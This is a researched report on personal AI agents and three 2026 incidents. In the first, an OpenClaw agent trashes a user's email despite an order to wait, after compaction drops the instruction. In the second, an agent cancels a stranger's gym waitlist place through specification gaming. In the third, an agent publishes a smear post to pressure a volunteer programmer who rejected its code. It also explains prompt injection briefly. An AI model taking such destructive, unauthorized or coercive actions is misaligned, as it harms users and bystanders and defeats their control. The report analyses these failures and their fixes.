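# Personal AI agents that act for their users: unexpected and unacceptable behaviour

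## What personal AI agents are and how widely they are used

A personal AI agent is software that acts on one person's behalf in their accounts or on their devices. It may read email, book a restaurant, pay for groceries or send a message under the user's name. It usually combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that turns the model's output into actions. Hobbyists could install one by late 2025, when the free, open-source agent OpenClaw came out. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched Muse, an agent for the general public, in September 2026.

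When someone asks a chatbot where to eat on Friday, it lists options, but the person still has to choose and book. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguished agents, which sense their environment, decide and act, from today's chatbots, which mainly generate responses. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Anyone can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, as The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) pointed out, but an assistant that misunderstands a request could disclose sensitive information before its user realises.

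An agent's principal is the person it acts for, who decides what it may do. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal hires a broker or a lawyer as an agent. The authorization scope is the set of actions the principal has allowed, either explicitly or by clear implication. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a table for two has implicitly allowed it to open the restaurant's booking page, but it is less clear whether they have allowed it to pay a $40 deposit. An agent that acts outside the scope is overstepping, even if no harm follows.

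### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Book a table for two at Lucia's on Friday at seven, and tell Sam." The language model cannot do either of these things by itself, because it only takes in and produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, connects it to the outside world by giving it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A tool here is a small program with a name and a description, such as one that makes bookings or one that sends messages.

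The harness first assembles the model's input: the maker's instructions, the list of tools, any notes from earlier conversations, and the new request. The model then produces a plan, often in ordinary sentences, such as checking Friday at seven, booking, finding Sam's number and sending a message. To make the first tool call, it outputs a few lines in a fixed format that name the booking tool and fill in the restaurant, day, time and number of guests. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool, and adds the result below the earlier text. In this case, the result is that Lucia's has no tables at seven but has some at 6:15 and 8:30.

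Now the model runs again, on the longer text. It might produce a question for the user and stop, or it might produce a second tool call that books the 8:30 table. The harness will run that call too, unless its makers have built in an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Suppose the booking goes through, and the confirmation includes a $25 charge for each guest who doesn't turn up. The address book contains two Sams, and the user wrote to one of them yesterday, so the next call texts that Sam in the user's name. Eventually the model produces a reply with no tool call: "All done! You're booked for Friday and I've told Sam." The harness shows this to the user and the loop ends.

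The user wrote one sentence, and the agent decided the time, the cancellation terms, which Sam the user meant and how to address him. Its closing message mentions none of these decisions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes such decisions as unavoidable, because people give agents short, incomplete instructions and so leave them a good deal of discretion along with the authority to act. The agent interprets the request, chooses the actions and writes the account of what it did, and at each stage it can complete the task in a way the user did not expect.

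The loop has two weak points, whatever the user asks for. The first is that a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. An inbox of several thousand messages may not fit, and the harness then has to drop or condense earlier text, which can include the user's instructions. The second is that web pages and emails enter the model as text, just as the user's request does. If an agent is booking dinner and the restaurant's page contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's contact list, the model may treat it as an order. Prompt injection is text planted in a page, email or file that an agent reads and mistakes for instructions.

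How much damage either can do depends on what the harness can reach. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), it can browse the web, read and write files, run commands on the machine, and send messages through email, WhatsApp and Telegram. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search engine, can do much less. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has made restaurant reservations in the United States since November 2025 and in the United Kingdom, through eight partner platforms, since April 2026.

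### How many people use them

Nobody has a good count of the people who use personal agents. The available figures measure different things, such as bookmarks and money raised, and nearly all come from North America.

OpenClaw's best-known statistic is its number of stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Pochampally and colleagues note that it had more than 370,000 by mid-2026. A star is a kind of bookmark that people can add with one click without ever installing the software, so the count measures interest rather than use. People can also use OpenClaw without starring it. In the same study, all 20 computer science undergraduates who took part had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable, which is a small sign of the gap between its fame and its use.

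The only large figures for actual use are Meta's. Meta introduced its agent, Muse, on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). Some weeks later, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal company data that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week, and that more than 4 million used it in some way. The others presumably just look at what Muse brings up unasked, since Meta advertises it as proactive. On 21 October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set Muse up and that about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. More than a quarter of the people using Muse shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200.

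These are a company's own numbers, reported to investors, and they cover the first six weeks of a heavily promoted free product. They still show that many people have let an agent spend real money.

Instinct is a start-up whose agent plans trips, orders groceries and telephones businesses. It does not appear to have published a user count, and the public figures are about its funding, which reflects what investors expect. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 28 September that investors had put in $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, four times the valuation reported about a month earlier.

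OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published user counts for the agents they offer to individuals either. Rijo notes that ChatGPT gained table booking through the review site Yelp in August 2026, but a launch date doesn't show how many people have tried the feature. According to Anthropic figures cited by Mittal and colleagues, the share of interactions with its programming agent, Claude Code, in which users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. This measures interactions rather than people, and most of them presumably involved software rather than personal tasks.

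Surveys measure more directly how many people let an agent act for them. The most careful survey of 2026 is probably Ipsos (2026), conducted for the research group Epoch AI in early March with 2,021 American adults. About half had used an AI service in the past week. Of that half, 9% had ever used a system that "autonomously completed tasks", compared with 48% who had asked an AI to search the web for them. The 9% amounts to between 4% and 5% of the whole sample, leaving out anyone who had tried an agent but used no AI that week.

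A larger survey, conducted by the public relations firm Channel V Media, produced a higher figure. In June 2026 the firm found that 8% of 7,675 American adults were using agentic AI and that 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. Rijo advises caution because the firm sells help with appearing in AI answers, did not disclose how it defined an agent for respondents, and put current use at 7% in its email to journalists. The 40% also includes everyone who picked at least one task from a list, and the most popular task, booking a restaurant, drew 12%. Only 18% of respondents called agents a good idea.

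Between one in 25 and one in 12 American adults, then, had used an agent by the middle of 2026. Both surveys predate Muse, so the share has probably risen. Chatbots are far more widely used. In June, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024.

### Will they spread further?

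Zuckerberg told the same investors that Meta expects Muse to serve "billions of people". The forecast is worth taking seriously because some 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day, and Meta plans to make Muse free for most of them and charge businesses a fee on the transactions Muse brings in. But Zuckerberg also said that Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, which is a reason for doubt. The plan depends on making Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and on new revenue that Meta has only started to build. Until then, Meta's advertising business has to cover the cost.

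The CMA's forecast, made in March, six months before Muse, is more guarded. It thinks that in the near term agents could plausibly watch prices or contract terms and take defined steps when these change, or coordinate several services within clear limits. Agents that manage a household's finances over the long run might come later, but the CMA calls such possibilities "highly uncertain" and notes industry commentary that companies may delay, shrink or abandon many current projects. On 30 October, the CMA and three other British regulators issued a joint statement on how they would work together "as the use of personal AI agents grows".

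Public attitudes could speed or slow the adoption of personal agents. In a June 2026 YouGov survey, 28% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let an AI handle their calls and messages without human oversight, and the same share would let one negotiate the price of a major purchase. Among people who use AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate, compared with 8% of those who never use AI. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that 19% of adults used AI at least six days a week in August, up from 8% in March. If using AI makes people more willing to delegate to it, the use of agents should grow as chatbot use has. But people who already like the idea of delegating to a machine may be the first to use AI every day. In another YouGov survey, 56% of Americans said they would not let an AI shop for them at all, and a further 24% would insist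 on approving every transaction.

### Unforeseen and unacceptable

When an agent does something its user dislikes, we can ask whether the user could have foreseen the action and whether the user would accept it. An angry user is likely to ask both at once, but the questions are separate, because a predictable action can still be unwelcome and a surprising one can please everyone. The dinner at Lucia's can illustrate each combination.

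| | The user would accept it | The user would not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user could have foreseen it** | The agent books Friday at seven, as asked, and texts Sam the address. | The agent always takes the earliest free table. The user has seen it do so before, asks anyway, and gets dinner at 5:15 for the third time. |
| **The user could not have foreseen it** | Lucia's has closed for the week because of a burst pipe. The agent books its sister restaurant around the corner and tells Sam. | The user has a work call until 7:30. The agent writes to the client, in the user's name, and moves it to Monday. |

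Automated systems surprised their users before language models existed, and studies of airline cockpits named the problem "automation surprise". As Pochampally and colleagues recount, Sarter and Woods documented how aviation operators became confused when cockpit automation took correct actions that they had not expected, because they did not have an accurate picture of what it would do next. Pochampally and colleagues see the same thing when an agent sends an email without warning, but they consider a general-purpose agent harder to anticipate than cockpit automation because it can do so many more things. A pilot can study the modes of an autopilot, but no manual lists everything an agent might do with a web browser, a credit card and an address book.

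Whether a person can predict an agent's action also depends on their experience with the agent. An engineer who has watched it make hundreds of bookings may fully expect it to move the client call, while a user who has seen it make two has no reason to. A maker's assurance that its agent is behaving normally therefore does little to show that the user could have predicted the action.

Acceptance also varies from person to person. Another user might be delighted to have the call moved. It doesn't always match what the user authorized, either. The agent that booked the sister restaurant overstepped, since the user had named Lucia's, but few people would mind. The 5:15 table, though unwelcome, arguably falls within what the user allowed, because the user had seen the agent's habit and asked again. The remedies also differ. A user who could not have foreseen an action needs a clearer view of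 what the agent is about to do, while a user who expected it and still objects needs a way to forbid it.

The students studied by Pochampally and colleagues regretted some actions even when they rated the outcome a success, because the agent had acted without showing them first. The researchers call this delegation regret.

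## An agent that deleted email after being told to wait

The best-known case of a personal agent overstepping happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For weeks it had sorted the mail in a test account, her "toy inbox", without trouble, so she started using it on her real one.

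The programmer Willison (2026) collected Yue's posts about what followed. She had told the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. According to Yue, the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier text with a shorter summary to free up space, and her instruction was lost in the process.

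Her screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows the agent running one command after another to trash her mail. One command, labelled "nuclear option" in a comment, covers everything older than 15 February that isn't on a "keep list". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and stopped it by killing every process on the machine. Her post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

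Accounts differ on how much she lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) says her entire inbox, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands of messages. TechBriefly says more than 200, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue's own posts give no number. The closest thing to a first-hand figure is "hundreds" of trashed and archived emails, which comes from an agent message in her screenshots, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. "Hundreds" is probably about right. "Entire inbox" is a literal reading of Yue's joke about a "speedrun", and it doesn't fit a command that spared recent mail and a keep list. She doesn't seem to have said whether she recovered the messages,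 but Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

This account relies entirely on Yue's posts and screenshots. PC Gamer wondered whether the episode was real, since she never tried the single word "stop". Researchers have since reproduced the mechanism she described, though.

### How compaction can lose an instruction

The *Compaction* page of OpenClaw's documentation describes the process. When the conversation approaches the model's limit, the harness has a language model summarise the older part. It then replaces the older text with the summary and leaves the most recent messages unchanged. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it.

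An instruction takes up very little of the context window. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens, each email takes up 500, and "suggest, but don't act until I tell you to" takes up 20. If we ignore everything else the harness sends, a test inbox of 100 emails takes up 50,000 tokens, so it fits easily and the instruction stays in the context window throughout.

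Now the agent opens an inbox of 5,000 emails, or 2.5 million tokens. If the harness compacts when the window is three-quarters full, it first does so after 300 emails. It keeps the latest 20,000 tokens word for word and has the other 130,000, including the instruction at the very start, summarised in 4,000. A summary that shrank everything in proportion would leave about six-tenths of a token for the instruction, so the instruction survives only if the summarising model picks it out as important. The harness then compacts again after about every 250 emails, or 19 times in all before the agent reaches the end of the inbox. If the instruction had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it would have about a 14% chance of surviving all 19.

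Summarising models tend not to pick out such instructions, because they are meant to keep the task moving. The prompt OpenClaw sends to the summariser, reprinted in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), includes an instruction to prune "stale, duplicate, or superseded details" from the previous summary. An order to wait can easily look stale hundreds of emails later. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. The same paper found that compaction barely changed models' scores on standard tasks, so a developer who checks only whether the agent finishes the job will see nothing wrong. This may be why the problem attracted so little notice.

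Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, restaged Yue's case. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it not to act until they said so. At 100,000 tokens the harness compacted the conversation into a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" restarted the agent without authorizing anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

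Those results make Yue's explanation credible but incomplete. Losing the instruction removes a restraint but doesn't give the agent a reason to delete, and in most of the sessions where the instruction disappeared, the agent still didn't delete anything. Something else in Yue's set-up may have contributed. Someone on X suggested that her configuration files told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had already removed every such line she could find and hadn't figured that part out yet. The word "too" in her request suggests another possibility. The agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, and a summary of that conversation could easily have described the job as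 clearing out inboxes. Only the summary itself would settle the matter, and Yue doesn't appear to have published it.

### Why the stop messages didn't stop it

A message to an agent goes to the harness, which can abort the run, hold the message until the run ends, or add it to the text that the model receives at its next step. Unless the harness aborts the run, the message has no effect while a command is running, because the model isn't processing any text then. This matters especially when one command does a lot of work. Another comment in Yue's screenshot reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a loop of that kind can go through hundreds of emails before the model runs again.

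OpenClaw did have an emergency stop. Its code compared each incoming message with a short list and aborted the run if the whole message matched. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change made around the time of the incident, shows that the list had previously contained the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Nothing Yue typed, including "STOP OPENCLAW", was on it. Nobody has established which version she was running, but if it was a recent one, the harness handled her messages as ordinary conversation.

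Other users soon told her that a plain "stop" would have worked. They were probably right, because the extra words in "Stop don't do anything" meant the software treated it as an ordinary message instead of a command. But it's strange to expect someone watching her mail disappear to think about phrasing. Anyone would understand what she wrote, and people who use a chatbot every day have learned that exact wording doesn't matter.

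### "Yes, I remember"

Afterwards, Yue asked the agent about her instruction. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied, according to The Daily Star. It apologised and said it had written a new rule into its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting.

The agent's reply is poor evidence for or against Yue's explanation that it lost the rule to compaction. Read literally, the reply contradicts her, because it implies that the agent still had the rule when it broke it. But Yue had asked whether it remembered being told to do nothing until she approved, so her question contained the rule. A model could produce the same apology from that question and the record of recent deletions, whether or not the rule was in its context window when it issued the commands. It has no separate record of the text it was working from an hour earlier, unless the harness saved one and the agent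 looks it up.

So the agent could have given the same answer whether it had lost the rule, kept it and deleted mail anyway, or reread the old conversation on disk before answering. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the summaries for the rule and counting deletions, without asking the agent for its reasons. The figure of "hundreds" is slightly more reliable, since the results of the commands may still have been in the agent's context. An apology doesn't change the model, so only the new line in the memory file could help the agent keep its promise that it wouldn't happen again.

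### A request does not block an action

Yue's instruction could influence the agent only as part of the text the model worked from, and nothing connected it to the delete command. Such instructions work quite well while they stay visible to the model. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later asked them to do something it prohibited. With the rule in full view, the models complied with it in all 189 trials. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials.

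Violations rose most, from 0% to 50%, for rules like Yue's, which forbid an ordinary action only because the user said so. They rose by only 6 percentage points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the rates are probably higher than most users would see.

Even when Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, so that it was visible to the agent, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. Their model is well behind the best available, and a stronger one might do better, but typing "don't delete anything" only makes deletion less likely. Blocking deletion requires a control outside the model. Yue could have given the agent read-only access to Gmail, which would then have rejected the same commands. Removing a delete tool from the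 agent's list would not have been enough, because OpenClaw can run any command on the computer. Approval prompts enforced by the harness can also block an action, though they have problems of their own.

### What a small trial can and cannot show

Yue trusted the agent because it had behaved well for weeks on a toy inbox, which was reasonable up to a point. But more weeks of this wouldn't have helped, because the toy inbox never exercised the part that failed. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, someone who watched all 100 sessions only up to compaction would have seen no mistakes and no sign that 30 would later fail.

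In one of their tests, summaries kept about 90% of users' instructions when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and gradually fewer as it approached 100,000. Long jobs also give agents more chances to make ordinary mistakes. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, as saying that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, such a system completes all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time.

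Small trials are still useful. A hundred emails are enough to find out whether an agent can tell an invoice from a newsletter, because that judgement is much the same for the thousandth email as for the tenth. But testing what happens when the context window fills up requires a trial as big as the real job, perhaps on a copy of the inbox or with read-only access.

### Was it a beginner's mistake?

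When someone asked, Yue herself called it a "rookie mistake tbh" and added that the weeks on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Many others agreed, often unkindly. Tom's Hardware considered it close to certain that an agent would eventually lose an instruction given only in the chat. OpenClaw's documentation explained compaction, and the software had a memory file where rules were safer than in the chat. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had warned that it was unfinished.

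It's a fair criticism of an expert but a much weaker defence of the product. Yue tested the agent for weeks, told it in plain words to wait, and removed instructions from its files that might make it too eager. Few users will do as much. Her mistake concerned a detail of how the software manages its memory, and the software gave little sign of it. Even now, OpenClaw compacts silently by default. If a director of alignment didn't apply the knowledge needed to avoid the mistake, it's hard to blame a user who may never have heard of a context window. Only someone who knew the software well could have foreseen the deletions, and hardly anyone would accept them.

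### What has changed since

OpenClaw fixed the stop command within days. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new stop phrases and give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases closely resemble hers. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now covers all three of her orders to stop. OpenClaw still matches only exact phrases, so it would treat "please leave my email alone" as conversation. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) reported in May that a new version passes such messages into the active run by default, so they reach the model sooner, although they take effect only at the model's next step.

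Preserving instructions has proved harder. OpenClaw (2026) had already documented one safeguard in January, a silent step before compaction in which the agent saves important notes to a file, so that step either didn't run in Yue's case or didn't save the instruction. The software now also reserves part of the summariser's input for the user's own older messages, carries a copy of the current request through repeated compactions, and in new installations checks the summary for pending requests. According to the documentation, if the checks keep failing, the harness uses the best summary it has, a fallback OpenClaw calls "deliberately lossy", and warns the user. If the summariser takes too long, the harness may drop older messages without summarising them, and no notice then appears in the chat.

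Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also relies on files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it reloads its main instruction file from disk after each compaction, but rules that apply only to certain folders are lost in the summary until the agent next opens a matching file. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes.

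Researchers have had good results from leaving the rules out of the summary and adding them back word for word afterwards. In Chen's main tests, this reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues built a version that finds the rules in the conversation automatically. It kept more than 90% of them, while the ordinary summarisers they tested kept an average of 17%.

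## Two agents that harmed strangers: a gym waiting list and an attack on a programmer

Summer Yue lost her own email to an agent she had chosen to install. In two other incidents of 2026, OpenClaw agents harmed people who had neither used nor made the agents. A gym member in Australia lost a place on a waiting list. In the other incident, a volunteer programmer turned down an agent's code, and the agent published an attack on his character.

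### The gym class

Andrew Bird is head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company, according to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) places him in Melbourne. Early in 2026 he set up OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to get him into popular classes at his gym. Bird explained in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the classes fill up fast and he was tired of refreshing the page.

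The story became widely known on 10 August, when ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported it. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the ABC report. Bird first asked the agent to book him a class. The agent used the booking software's API, the set of commands that other programs use to communicate with the software, and soon reported that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

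Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person who was first on the list, which moved Bird up to third.

Bird told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The software did check identity when someone joined a waiting list, so the agent could remove another customer but not put them back. The removed customer would have to rejoin at the end of the queue. Bird then had the agent draft an email telling the software company about the flaw, and approved it with "Yeah, send it".

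Nobody appears to have told the customer. The software company told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic didn't respond to the broadcaster's request for comment. Bird was alarmed at the time but fairly relaxed later. He told ABC that it was "not the end of the world", but a warning to use the agent responsibly.

### Where the accounts differ

Bird had already written about the episode on Affinda's website in April, the week that Anthropic announced its Mythos model and four months before the ABC report. He wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waiting list, but he didn't say that it had done so or mention his question about moving up. Someone who read only the post would think that the agent had found a flaw and helped to report it, and that nobody had lost anything.

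Our evidence for the removal is therefore ABC's report, but it is fairly specific. It quotes the agent's messages, and The Next Web gives 8.48 pm as the time of the message in which the agent said it couldn't restore the customer. This suggests the reporters saw the conversation. An employee writing on his company's website also had an obvious reason to leave out the customer who lost a place.

The accounts also disagree about whether the agent removed the customer before or after Bird asked his question. According to The Next Web, it had already done so when he asked. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* put the removal after the question. In the passage of the ABC report that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Bird asked and the agent "came back" and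 told him what it had done. This places the agent's message after the question but doesn't show when the removal happened.

The removal probably came after Bird asked about his position, since the agent had little reason to tamper with the queue before then. The phrase "came back" also suggests that it had gone off to try something. The harness's command log would show the order, but Bird doesn't seem to have published it.

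There are smaller differences too. One of Schneier's readers noticed that the bookings were "months" ahead in one part of the story and "several weeks" ahead in another. Axios reports that the agent made such bookings, while Bird wrote only that it could.

Other readers doubted the whole story because Bird's employer sells AI. A test by the security firm Aikido makes it more believable. Aikido built a simulated gym with similar flaws and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it through OpenClaw. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another simulated customer's reservation in two.

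Aikido's test shows that the same model and harness can behave as ABC described without anyone tampering with them, but it can't prove what happened in Melbourne. Aikido also has an interest in showing that software needs better security. Two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means meeting the literal goal in a way that defeats what the person wanted. Schneier compares systems that do this to genies, which grant a wish exactly as worded. He says he used to present examples of it in his talks as hypotheticals.

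Bird's position on the waiting list was the number of people ahead of him plus one, so with three people ahead, he was fourth. He would move up to third if one of them dropped out or if someone removed one of them. Either would meet the goal of a lower number, but an agent can't make a stranger drop out. If it looks for something it can do to lower the number, it is left with removing people.

Any gym member would rule that out without thinking about it. People seldom have to say so, because booking apps normally have no button for cancelling a stranger's place. Bird's agent was using the commands underneath the app, where the only limits were those the server enforced, and the server didn't stop users from cancelling each other's places. The agent seems to have treated whatever the server accepted as something it was allowed to do for Bird.

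The early bookings fit the same pattern. Booking classes months ahead satisfied Bird's request but broke the gym's rule, which presumably exists to give other members a fair chance at popular classes. In this instance the agent may not have acted against Bird's wishes at all, but it got around a limit the gym manager had set.

The removal is a less clear example, because the agent called it a test. Perhaps it was only trying to answer Bird's question accurately, and cancelling something was the quickest way to find out whether a cancellation would work. That would still be a serious error of judgement. The agent tried a destructive command on a real customer before finding out whether it could reverse the result, whereas a professional security tester gets permission first and uses a dummy account. As with the apology in Yue's case, though, the agent's description of its own action is weak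 evidence of why it acted.

Graham Barlow, a TechRadar journalist quoted by The Next Web, thinks agents cheat because "nobody told them what counts as cheating". He now ends every request by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to do nothing irreversible without asking. This covers both things Bird's agent did, but the experiments on Yue's case showed that a model can lose or ignore an instruction given only as text.

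### How far did Bird's question invite it?

The security researcher Florian Roth argued on X that talk of an agent running loose is misleading, because Bird asked his agent to find a way to jump the queue when the gym offered no legitimate one. A reader of Schneier's blog made the same point more bluntly, asking why a man who wanted to move up was alarmed when he did.

Roth's argument is stronger than it looks, because the agent had already told Bird that it could get past the gym's booking limit. Someone who hears that and then asks about the top of the waiting list can expect the agent to look for another way past the rules. "Can you move me up?" can also be a polite request, like "can you pass the salt?", and a model that has learned from human conversation will often treat it as one.

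Still, Bird only asked whether something was possible, which invited the agent to look for a loophole but not to try one out on a stranger. A sensible human assistant would have told him that the only way was to delete other people's bookings, and let him decide whether he wanted that. His reaction suggests that he didn't.

If The Next Web has the order right, the question can't have prompted the agent's action, because the customer was already gone by then. The first request didn't invite it either. Engadget's Lawrence Bonk pointed out that every AI company shows off bookings when it sells agents, and asked whether Bird should have specified that the agent book the gym class without any hacking.

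### What Australia's cyber agency advised

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, responded the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) said the user "didn't explicitly approve" the removal and gave it as an example of specification gaming, a risk its earlier guidance on agents had covered. It also listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things that make such behaviour more likely.

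ASD told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to avoid giving them broad access or authority to make decisions. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does, particularly where other companies' services or other users are involved. It advised organisations to assume that agents will find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale, to scan their software for flaws, and to check properly who is using their services.

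The first piece of advice wouldn't have helped Bird, because booking a gym class would have passed ASD's test as a low-risk, non-sensitive task. The risk came from the state of the gym's software, which he had no way of knowing about. Human review is more promising, since most people would have stopped if asked to approve cancelling someone else's reservation. But it helps only if the agent has to ask before each such command and the user understands what the command does.

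ASD's advice to organisations addresses the actual fault, which was a missing check in the gym's software. The supplier already made this kind of check elsewhere and could have prevented the removal by adding one more.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

The other case began in February 2026 with matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the affair, he puts its downloads at about 130 million a month.

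An OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Willison writes that the agent was responding to a request for a minor speed improvement, which the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue", meaning an easy task for a newcomer. One of Shambaugh's readers traced the agent's name to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, and the agent's profile was full of crab and lobster emoji.

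Shambaugh closed the request, which was routine because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a link to a 1,100-word blog post it had written about him. It called him a gatekeeper in the title and accused him of prejudice. The blogger Jonas (2026) adds in *The Accountability Gap* that the post portrayed him as an insecure man guarding his "fiefdom" because he feared competition from machines.

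Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. If so, the attack resembles specification gaming, because the agent tried to get its code accepted by pressuring the reviewer instead of satisfying him. Bird's agent did move him up the waiting list, but the attack on Shambaugh got no code into matplotlib.

A programmer blogging at jmason.ie (2026) at first laughed at the agent's post about its rejected patch, then decided that Shambaugh had a serious point about his reputation. In a passage quoted on the blog, Shambaugh wrote that a person who found the post by searching for his name would be confused but might ask him about it or check GitHub to see what had happened. He was less sure how another AI agent would interpret it. An agent screening job applicants, for instance, might take the accusations at face value.

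Shambaugh also thought he was an unusually well-prepared target, and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He explained in his third post that he knew right away that the author was a program and not an obsessive person who might hurt him. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he had time to publish a reply the same day.

### The personality file and the absent operator

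About a week later, the person running the agent came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reported in his fourth post that the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

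An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a text file called SOUL.md, which the harness supplies to the model. According to Jonas, MJ Rathbun's file gave the agent aggressive, high-status traits and described it as a "scientific programming God", but did not order it to do harm.

This may help explain the attack, because a language model continues text in a way that fits what came before. If the text describes a brilliant programmer with a high opinion of himself, and a volunteer then rejects his code, an indignant reply fits the character well. Programmers whose code was rejected have written many angry posts online. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the same agent with a more modest file, so it remains only a plausible explanation.

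The agent could also edit the file, so before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked to see the file's history as well as its contents. A line that the operator wrote in January would point to a quite different cause from one that the agent added after a week of arguments.

The operator supervised the agent very little. Jonas reports that the operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. The agent later wrote that it had received guidance after the incident to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens on arguing. Shambaugh thought this comment was confused and gave it little weight, because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and, according to Shambaugh, didn't explain why.

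### Did a person order the attack?

With help from a reader, Shambaugh compiled a record of the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

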